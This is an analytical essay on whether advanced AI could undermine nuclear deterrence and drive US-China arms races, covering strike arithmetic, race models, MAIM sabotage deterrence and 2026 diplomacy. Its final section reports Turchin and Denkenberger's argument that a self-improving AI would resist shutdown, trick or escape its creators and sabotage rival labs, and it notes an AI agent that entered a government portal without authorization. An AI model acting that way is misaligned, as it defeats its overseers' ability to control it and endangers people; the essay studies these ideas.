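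From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but it was never good enough for a disarming strike. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so such a strike fails if it misses even one submarine. Winter-Levy cites an analysis in which Tom Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for 20 years or more. But if superintelligence fits decades of research into a few years, as in the strategic argument, that forecast may not hold for so long.

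### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. Crews hide them in tunnels and under bridges and netting, and tend to move them at night or under cloud. AI is more likely to help find these launchers, because the United States probably already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of photographs for training a system to recognise them.

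In most public models of such an attack, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where a truck carrying a launcher might be, so it doesn't need the truck's exact location. AI helps by shrinking that area, and the defender can enlarge it again by driving faster. A truck that moves at 30 kilometres an hour for 20 minutes could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where a satellite last detected it, an area of about 314 square kilometres. At 60 kilometres an hour the area is four times as large, though roads limit where the truck can go. A route picked at random is as hard to predict as the coin toss of Fearon's general.

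Other countermeasures are just as crude, and most don't require AGI. The defender can hang netting over roads and build trucks that look and behave like launchers. In a crisis, it could shoot down satellites and move its launchers during the gap in coverage, though the attack would be highly provocative.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

If a country has 100 launchers and an attacker destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is *p*¹⁰⁰.

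| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

An attacker with a 99% chance of disabling each of a defender's 100 launchers would have only a 37% chance of disabling all of them, assuming the outcomes are independent. If the defender doubled its force to 200 launchers, that chance would fall to 13%.

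Firing more missiles at each launcher helps only up to a point, because the attacker has to find the launcher first. If it has a 97% chance of finding each of 100 launchers, it has only about a 5% chance of destroying them all, even with perfect weapons. Success therefore depends heavily on sensors, which makes cheap decoys a very useful defence.

### A failure that all the launchers share

The calculation above assumes that what happens to one launcher tells us nothing about the others. A successful attack on the command system would break that assumption, because it could stop all 100 from firing at once. If such an attack works with probability *c*, and the attacker otherwise has to rely on destroying launchers one by one, then

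chance of no retaliation = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*¹⁰⁰.

An attacker with a 95% success rate against each launcher has only a 0.6% chance of escaping retaliation. Adding a cyberattack that works half the time raises that chance to about 50%, a larger gain than improving the success rate per launcher to 99%.

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible and the most uncertain of the ways AI might threaten a command system. The American command system has more than 150 components, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. An AI that is very good at finding software flaws might blind the warning systems or block the order to fire. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack the system outright but could use such flaws to confuse the defender or delay its response. A delay would matter if the attacker also fired submarine missiles on low, fast trajectories,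 because these can cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes.

Nuclear states can make their launchers less dependent on a common system by isolating important computers from outside networks, using different software and radio frequencies in different places, and giving senders and receivers printed tables of random codes. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. A state may still be able to retaliate even if its leadership is killed or cut off. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand, or Perimeter, to launch a counterattack automatically if the leadership appeared to be dead.

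Fearon adds that such an attack would have temporary effects. The victim would eventually restore its communications, so the attacker would have to destroy the launchers or overthrow the government before that happened. The *c* in the formula therefore overstates what a cyberattack achieves, unless the rest of the strike is ready to follow.

Shared failures can also ruin the attacker's plan. Suppose an attacker targets 100 launchers and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance that no launcher survives is 37%. If the same software guides every weapon, and it either works everywhere or fails everywhere, that chance rises to 99%, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 launchers survive. The attacker's decision then depends on whether the chance of failure really is 1% and not 10%, and nobody can learn that from the average success rate.

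### Near-perfect missile defence

Missile defence would help make up for an imperfect first strike. Suppose the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of the 100 launchers, each survivor fires one warhead, and interceptors stop 90% of those. Each launcher then has a 0.5% chance of landing a warhead, and the chance that none lands is about 61%, compared with 0.6% without interceptors. A surviving submarine would be much harder to defend against, since intercepting 90% of its 200 warheads would still let 20 through.

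A long-range missile travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrives in less than 30 minutes. In that time the defence has to detect the launch, predict the path and tell warheads from decoys, possibly for hundreds of missiles at once. AI could help with each of these steps and perhaps design lighter, more agile interceptors. But the AI would have to learn to recognise enemy decoys from tests that the enemy can hide or falsify. Winter-Levy estimates that an American system could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

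*Situational Awareness* cites Iran's attack on Israel, in which Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of 300 missiles. The same rate against 300 nuclear missiles would be extraordinary, but three would still get through. Israel is also small, and Winter-Levy warns that protecting small areas from small rockets is vastly easier than protecting a continent from a full-scale nuclear attack.

Pimpale replies that these obstacles are mostly financial. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side relying on defence runs out of money first. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the engineering and paperwork, and the leading country's costs could fall about tenfold. That country could then afford to keep tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an idea from the 1980s that the United States abandoned because of its cost.

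Pimpale's figures do not quite support his conclusion. He says that more interceptors would make sense at $100,000 each, but that would require a hundredfold fall from $10 million. A tenfold fall would only match the price of the missile, and decoys are often much cheaper than either. Even the tenfold fall is uncertain. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and development takes 28–48% of spending, and sales and administration take 21–22%. If AI made both free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects parts to get cheaper too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars of hardware. Savings like that would have to be common for total costs to fall tenfold.

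Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel thousands of miles on its own. Fearon notes that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and asks why they could not also bring in small nuclear devices. His only reply to the suggestion that AGI would catch every smuggler is that this "would really be something". His doubt is probably justified, but he offers little argument for it.

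### A strike that nobody can rehearse

Fearon concludes that AGI will not end mutual vulnerability. His best argument is that an attacker could not know beforehand whether a disarming strike would work. Such a strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right at nearly the same moment, and no country can run a realistic test of it against a rival's actual forces.

Under a standard statistical rule, an engineer needs about 3,000 successful trials in a row to be 95% confident that a weapon works at least 99.9% of the time. A simulation can run that many trials in an afternoon, but any mistakes in its model of the enemy will carry over into the results. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that gave the location of all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty, and would risk the country on it being right.

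Edward Geist of RAND goes further, arguing that combining so many sensor readings may be too complex for any computer, however advanced. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Geist also expects AI to improve military deception. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he calls AI that preserves deterrence in this way a "fog of war machine."

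The testing argument applies less to some parts of the strike than to others. A navy could secretly follow a rival's submarines for a year and count how often it lost track of one, and it could test interceptors against its own missiles. It would then know a good deal about its chances, but it still could not rehearse the simultaneous attack or find out which countermeasures the rival was saving for a real war.

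### Whether the strike has to be perfect

An attacker may be willing to accept some retaliation. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons would be pointless because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. But American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats the loss of two cities as very different from the loss of 20. On that view, some leader might choose the terrible outcome in the table's 95% row over a worse one. Better odds could also make threats more believable, even without a strike.

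Some improvements in first-strike weapons do not need AI. Pimpale draws on 2017 work by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who found that missiles had become much more accurate since the Cold War and could eventually land within metres of their targets. Cold War planners made up for poor aim with warheads of hundreds of kilotons, whose fallout would have killed millions. Pimpale argues that accurate missiles would need much smaller warheads, and that the deaths might number in the tens of thousands. That would weaken the moral taboo on nuclear weapons as well as the technical barrier to a first strike. But accuracy helps most against silos. It is useless against a launcher that the attacker has not found, and bombarding wide areas to destroy mobile launchers would again cause heavy fallout.

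Fearon guesses that few leaders would plan such an attack in cold blood even if the odds improved, and the United States did not launch one during its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI that can reliably locate missile submarines could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. That fear could cause trouble even if the capability is imaginary, as Karl Mueller argues about perception generally. Some remedies are also dangerous. Letting junior officers launch missiles makes a government harder to disarm but more likely to start a war by accident.

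AI is most likely to defeat a deterrent if it advances quickly, because all the countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy accepts that a very fast takeoff could open a window in which the leading state's abilities improve before its rivals adapt. He thinks the window could be larger if the breakthrough is in analysing data that the state already collects, because rivals might not notice. They would certainly notice thousands of new satellites and interceptors. Even after a sudden breakthrough, the leading state would still have to write and test new plans and persuade its president.

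### Whether humans can judge the question at all

The methods discussed so far are ones that people have already thought of. Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. They also criticise Fearon for seeming to discount superintelligence because nobody can conceive of it. They note that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real risk.

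The gorilla analogy is a good argument against the claim that superintelligence could *never* disarm a nuclear power, since no list of countermeasures covers a method that nobody has imagined. But it is not evidence that such a method exists or that a disarming strike is likely. Being hard to conceive of does not make a threat probable or improbable, and the same reasoning allows for defences that nobody has imagined. The analogy does give a reason to be less confident in any estimate, including Fearon's.

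The analogy also leaves out obstacles that come from a lack of information rather than a lack of imagination, such as a route chosen at random. A superintelligence might instead target the people who have the information. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge of nuclear weapons, though he doubts that these weapons would then be among the five biggest problems.

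A human government would also have difficulty exploiting a method beyond human imagination, because the less it understands a plan, the less it can check the plan before risking the country on it. A method it could test safely would be an exception. *Situational Awareness* mentions the possibility of deactivating nuclear weapons remotely, which a government could test on its own warheads. It would still have to trust that the method worked on the enemy's warheads, which it had probably never examined.

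## How rivalry pushes states to arm before AGI arrives

A government that fears a rival will develop superintelligence first has a reason to strengthen its forces now, even without knowing whether superintelligence could defeat its nuclear deterrent. A rival that sees this buildup has a reason to respond. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make others less secure and lead them to arm, even if neither side wants a war.

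The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state can safely ignore a neighbour's concrete bunkers, for example, because they cannot be used to invade. It is unclear whether AI will help attackers more than defenders, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether a given AI system is meant for attack or defence.

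### Counting a rival's AI

Suppose an American company builds a data centre to run office software. Chinese analysts can use satellite images of the halls, cooling plant and power lines to estimate how many chips are inside, but they can't see what the chips are computing. The same machines could summarise insurance claims one day and search Chinese networks for flaws the next, with no visible change to the outside of the building.

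Differences in software widen the uncertainty. If Chinese analysts know the number of chips at an American site to within 20%, but American software may be anywhere from one to three times as efficient as China's, then the site's real capacity is between 0.8 and 3.6 times what a chip count would suggest. A cautious Chinese general plans for the highest estimate, and so does an American general who makes the same calculation about China, so both prepare for a stronger opponent than they probably face.

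Rendall and colleagues add that two governments with different estimates may both expect to win a war, and so may be willing to fight one. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces. They also worry that a weaker state that is losing ground might automate decisions about launching nuclear weapons, which it could do with software far short of AGI.

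The security dilemma predicts that frightened states will arm, but not necessarily with AI. A country that fears an AI-guided disarming strike could reasonably spend its money on decoys and quieter submarines instead.

### The arms-control "dead zone"

States sometimes escape a security dilemma by agreeing to limits and checking that the other side keeps them. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why this is so hard with AI. They argue that the difficulty depends on how easily an inspector can tell a military version of a technology from a civilian one, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces.

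AI is hard to bring under arms control because its military and civilian forms are often functionally identical and both are spread through the economy. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. Any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose military and commercial secrets, so governments would not accept it. Tanks, by contrast, are easy to tell from tractors. Centrifuges can enrich uranium for either a power station or a bomb, but a country keeps them in a few plants, which inspectors can watch without touring its banks and barracks.

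One proposal is to make military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI in general. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set standards for military systems, such as watermarks that others can verify, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for compliant products and help with the cost of compliance, and companies outside the cartel could lose access to valuable markets.

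This might work for a drone that has to carry a special chip. It looks much weaker for a general-purpose model, since an army could secretly run an unmarked civilian copy on ordinary machines. States that expected AGI to be decisive would have the most to gain from cheating. Still, the cartel could reduce suspicion about the many ordinary military systems that states will buy in the meantime, and it does not require every government to sign a treaty.

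### A model of the race

If states cannot agree on limits, they may race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal model of an AI race, shows how this could affect safety. In the model, teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability set by chance and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions take time, and the team with the highest score wins.

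The winner's AI works properly with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap *g*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − *g*, which gives the follower an expected payoff of about *s* − *g*. If the follower lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking therefore pays when

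*s* − *g* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *g* ÷ *e*.

The leader can stay in front only if its safety level is no higher than the gap divided by enmity (*g* ÷ *e*). With a gap of 0.2 and maximum enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, it can choose a safety level of 0.5 and still stay in front.

Adding teams raises the chance of disaster, because the gap between the two most capable teams tends to shrink. The table gives the average chance of disaster when enmity is at its maximum and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

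| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability, even its own | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

Armstrong and his co-authors pointed out a surprising result in the two right-hand columns, which is that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing has to choose a moderate level of safety. Once teams know where they stand, a close race pushes the leader to cut almost every precaution. But the size and even the direction of the effect depend on enmity. With two teams and an *e* of 0.5, the same equations give zero risk when no team knows any team's capability, 56% when each knows only its own, and 42% when every team knows every team's. In that case, teams that already know their own capability would be safer if they shared the information.

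The danger also falls if differences in skill matter more than the time saved by skipping precautions, because a leader who is far ahead can be careful without losing the lead.

The model explains why racing teams might neglect safety, but it does not by itself predict weaponisation. No team in it builds a weapon, the disaster is an accident, the loser never retaliates, and the winner does nothing to the loser beyond what enmity already includes. Military fears matter in the model only as a reason for high enmity, *e*. A government that expects the winner to conquer it will put *e* close to 1, while one that expects to buy the winner's software a year later will put it close to 0.

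### When a state would attack first

A state that is losing a race can also try to stop its rival. In a preventive attack, a state strikes now to keep a rival from becoming stronger later. A simple condition describes when this would pay. Let *q* be the chance that the rival succeeds if left alone, *s* the chance that the attack stops it, *L* the loss if the rival wins, and *C* the cost of attacking. (Here *s* no longer stands for safety.) Without an attack, the state expects to lose *q* × *L*. With one, it pays *C* and still expects to lose *q* × (1 − *s*) × *L*. Attacking is therefore better if

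*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a government thinks its rival has a 30% chance of success, an attack has a 50% chance of preventing that, and it would lose 45% of everything it has at stake if the rival won. Attacking would then reduce its expected loss by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.0675, or about 7% of everything at stake, so the attack is worthwhile only if its expected harm to the government is smaller than that. If nuclear war would destroy everything, a 7% chance of starting one is already too high, even without counting lost trade, lost allies or conventional casualties.

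| Situation | *q* | *s* | *L* | Attack pays only if *C* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Leaders doubt that AGI is near | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| The rival has spread its computers widely | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| The rival is visibly in an intelligence explosion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

For now, realistic values probably fall near the two lowest results. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would keep their estimate of *q* small whatever its true value. On cost, they cite Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack and note that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and a large cluster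 of computers training a model looks much more harmless than a missile site.

Rendall and colleagues warn that this could change. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, which is far above any limit in the table. Either Kennedy thought he had more to lose than the example assumes, or leaders in a crisis do not weigh risks this way. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also point to Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would give the United States and China another reason to fight over the island.

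The condition leaves out what happens if the attack fails. A rival that survives a bombing and then reaches superintelligence may treat the attacker much worse than it otherwise would have. Most attacks would only delay the rival, but the condition covers only those that stop it for good or achieve nothing. A two-year delay helps a state that is about to catch up far more than one that is ten years behind.

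Attacks with small downsides pass the test most easily. Suppose a hidden cyberattack has a 15% chance of stopping the rival, but its downside is only 1% of what is at stake. With the other values unchanged, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.45, or about 2%, so the attack is worthwhile even though it will probably fail. A government might therefore try to corrupt the software in a rival's data centre even if it would never bomb the building.

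### Deterrence by sabotage

The Hendrycks group's *Superintelligence Strategy* sets out a strategy in which states would deter one another's bids for superintelligence by threatening this kind of sabotage. The paper calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction".

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence in which each major power watches its rivals' AI projects through satellites, hackers and spies. If a project seems about to give its owner control over everyone else, most likely by letting large numbers of AI systems improve AI with little human involvement, a rival sabotages it. The rival starts quietly, perhaps with an insider who spoils a training run. If that fails, it moves to open cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and at the extreme it fires missiles at the building. Since every government knows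 its rivals can do this, none expects a bid for dominance to succeed, and none makes one. The paper argues that this already describes the world fairly well, because AI projects are so easy to disrupt.

In terms of the condition above, they believe *s* is high and *C* is low. Most of their critics dispute one or the other.

MAIM is also harder to sustain than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power only has to retaliate after someone attacks it, but under MAIM a state has to attack first, in peacetime, based on what its spies believe about another country's software.

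Detection is an obvious difficulty. Sceptics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in their 2025 critique *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that a government could see a breakthrough coming when the decisive step might be a better algorithm on machines that were already running. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that a frontier project is hard to hide because it needs a huge data centre and many employees, whose phones and laptops an intelligence agency can break into. This is a reasonable answer for today's openly commercial laboratories, but it would be a worse one for a secret state programme, which is the kind of project that rivals would most want to detect.

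Even a government that can see all of a rival's AI work has to decide when to act. AI already helps to write the code for new AI, so the dangerous stage may not begin on any single day. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues for red lines early enough to leave time for a response. MAIM's defenders answer that deterrence has often worked with vague thresholds, and that governments can make this one clearer by talking to each other. But vagueness is more tolerable when both sides can see the forbidden act once it happens. If they cannot, one government may ignore a warning because it thinks it has not crossed the line.

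Another objection is that a state could divide the work among many sites, bury some of them and keep copies of the model elsewhere, so that no single strike would stop it. The reply is that the largest training runs need many chips in close communication, which makes them concentrated and fragile. Spreading the chips out makes training slower and less efficient, and a slower project may lose its lead. An attacker can also target what the sites share, such as their software or the few people who understand it. The reply is weaker once training is over, because a finished model can run almost anywhere that has enough chips.

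Escalation is the gravest problem with MAIM, because its last steps involve one nuclear power firing on another's territory. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, calls for states to agree in advance on what each level of sabotage means, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. It argues that an unrestrained race would also risk war. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks alone could stop a rival's AI project. If they could not, the threat depends on missiles, and a government may doubt that its rival would fire them.

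### How the threat of sabotage brings in the military

Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to avert an attack on an AGI project. A government can protect the project so that an attack looks unlikely to work, threaten to retaliate, or offer the would-be attacker something better than attacking, such as transparency or shared technology. He notes that it is hard to threaten retaliation convincingly when the attack may be an untraceable cyberattack, assassination or act of sabotage.

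A frontier laboratory needs the state both to protect it and to retaliate if it is attacked. It can hire guards and security engineers, but it cannot shoot down a missile or tap telephones abroad to find a foreign agent. If its managers take the threat seriously, they will need help from intelligence agencies and perhaps the armed forces. Those agencies will want to vet the staff and inspect the networks, and they may ask the company to move its most valuable work to a guarded site. To threaten retaliation on the company's behalf, the government has to declare a private data centre a vital national interest.

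Using soldiers to guard a model gives officials access to it and some power over the people who run it, although this is not weaponisation, because the soldiers are not using the model to fight. It also worsens the security dilemma. A foreign analyst who was unsure whether a data centre was military would naturally conclude that it was after seeing air-defence batteries next to it.

Protecting a laboratory can make it safer in the long run but give a rival reason to attack sooner. Suppose a sabotage campaign has a 50% chance of success today but only a 10% chance once the laboratory has moved underground. With the values used earlier, the largest loss the attacker would accept falls from about 7% to about 1% of what is at stake. An attacker that expected to lose 5% would therefore find the campaign worthwhile before the move but not after it. Mueller's third approach, reassurance, avoids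 this problem, though a government that has moved its best laboratory underground will find it hard to reassure its rivals.

### Whether speed makes the race safer

In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues for getting through the dangerous period before AGI quickly. She thinks the main danger is a long "pre-AGI zone" in which states know little about each other's capabilities and intentions and may badly misjudge both. A faster and more open race could give them consistent expectations and a shared view of the risks. She describes AGI as "cognitive infrastructure" as well as a weapon, and suggests that once it arrives it could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings.

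Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, sees the race itself as the danger. In his chapter, he argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences grow as the systems become more powerful. He forecast in 2025 that AI could do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and that it would make cyberwarfare and developing biological weapons much easier. He also warns that a state that believes its rival is about to neutralise its deterrent may feel forced to strike first.

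Kreps is right that ignorance can cause wars, but her remedy needs openness as well as speed, and a race tends to produce speed without openness. Better information may not calm the losing state either. While a government thinks its rival has a 30% chance of success, it can hope the rival will fail. If it learns that the chance is 90%, the maximum losses it would accept to attack triple. A short race would help only if the losing state had too little time to act on what it had learned. In the Armstrong model, a close race between bitter enemies is dangerous even if both have full information. The evidence therefore favours Brundage's view, at least while enmity between the leading powers is high.

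Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), whose title refers to proposals for a crash programme, such as the 2024 recommendation to Congress. They argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, rivals have a strong motive to attack before anyone gets it. A system that powerful would also be hard to control, and whoever controlled it could escape democratic checks. A government that doubts superintelligence would be powerful enough to pose these dangers has much less reason to race.

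They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. The difference depends on what a state gains by racing while its rival holds back. Take these illustrative payoffs for one state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 1 |

Suppose a state gets 4 if both it and its rival hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. Both do best by holding back, and a state races only because it fears that its rival will. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above 50%. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the state would face a prisoner's dilemma.

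Much of the disagreement about racing is about that number. People who expect the United States to control its superintelligence, and to get there before anyone attacks, will put it at 5 or higher. Katzke and Futerman put it lower because they expect the winner to face the same dangers as everyone else. Even if they are right, states still need a reason to trust each other. Suppose better monitoring lets a state notice cheating early, so that being the only one to hold back is worth 0.5 instead of 0. Restraint then pays when *p* is above a third. The dead zone makes that kind of early warning very difficult.

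### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues judge that the race to superintelligence has not fully started, because China does not yet appear determined to reach it. They describe the race mainly as a narrative that has taken hold in the United States, where Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They recommend that Washington work on safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking a full race.

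China's published plans fit this view. The "AI Plus" plan its government issued in August 2025 sets targets for spreading AI through industry and public services, but no date for AGI. However, published plans are weak evidence about secret programmes, and a country that already has the engineers and data centres can change its plans quickly.

Chip sales are ambiguous evidence of whether China is racing to build superintelligence. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A country that put this race above everything else would presumably buy every chip it could. Bessent says China wants to build its own chips, which also suits a country preparing for a longer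 contest. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

China can also arm itself with AI without racing to superintelligence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that the Chinese armed forces want AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. Any capable army would want that, whether or not it expected AGI.

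### What the US-China dialogue has produced

China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A day later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a standing "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China confirmed both in nearly the same words but used the term "AI" instead of "Super Intelligence", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next exchange was due in November.

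Before that month's summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, compare ways of testing advanced models and set up direct warnings of serious incidents, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported. The channel was still not operating on 16 November. The two sides had mostly relied on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters.

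The channel could still be useful, because sabotage and accidents can look alike. In 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health data portal without authorization. If a similar agent had entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might have taken it for a deliberate attack, especially if it already expected MAIM-style sabotage. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no attack was under way.

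Even with a telephone line, both governments would still have to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that they would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affected nuclear command systems. That would require officials to recognise within minutes that AI was involved.

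Trump and Xi also reached a spoken understanding about weapons at the summit on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported only a more general statement from Xi, that AI should always remain under human control. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks includes the understanding.

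Bessent also described the arrangement in two ways. In one sentence, AsiaOne reports, he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but in another he said only that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Under the narrower version, a president could approve an offensive and leave AI to choose every target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be very hard, because a weapon that waits for an officer's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't.

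The United States and China have so far announced no limits on how capable their AI may become or how much of it their armies may buy. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China objected. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

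## Whether an AI system would arm itself

An AI system with goals of its own might seek weapons even if nobody built it for war. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that almost any self-improving AI with sufficiently large goals would develop a "militarization drive".

Their broad definition of militarisation covers creating "instruments able to kill the opponent or change his will without negotiations", as well as strategies for winning a contest for global domination. They follow the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz in judging war by its effect on the enemy's will and survival rather than by the hardware used. A cyberattack that wipes a competitor's hard drives can therefore count, as can late-night phone calls to intimidate a rival researcher. This breadth makes the prediction easier to fulfil, because an AI could meet the definition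 by frightening a programmer, without commanding any missiles.

### From survival to weapons

The argument starts from instrumental goals, which an agent seeks because they help with almost any final aim. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that very different AI systems would share a few such goals, including survival and resources. Nick Bostrom's later list adds protecting one's goals from change, becoming more intelligent and developing better technology. Even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

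Turchin and Denkenberger add a further step. Suppose an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible, for ever. Other people and machines want the same metal and energy for something else, and some of them could switch the AI off. Its goal is not secure while they can do so, so it needs the means to defeat them. They describe five kinds of enemy:

| Enemy | Why the AI might fear it | What the AI might do |
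|---|---|---|
| Its owners or creators | They can confine it or switch it off | Trick them, or escape through flaws in their software |
| Nation states | They hold most of the world's power | Disable their nuclear weapons, which they would regard as an act of war |
| Other teams building AI | They may create a competitor | Erase their data, put errors in their code or intimidate their staff |
| Other AIs | They may be equally capable | Make a deal with them, or prepare to fight |
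| Hypothetical enemies | A rival may appear later, on Earth or from space | Keep arming |

The last row gives the AI a reason never to disarm. It could spend most of its resources preparing for a war with aliens that may not exist, and never get round to its original goal. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to the Soviet Union, which spent heavily on its armed forces at the expense of the workers it was supposed to serve.

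They also argue that an AI with more complicated goals would face the same pressure. It would have to concentrate on winning until the struggle was over, as civilians put on uniforms in wartime, or lose to a rival that did. They say that an AI with no interest in world domination would have too little effect to matter. That conclusion is hasty, because many AIs with modest goals could together help governments catch an ambitious one.

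### Takeoff speed and the number of rivals

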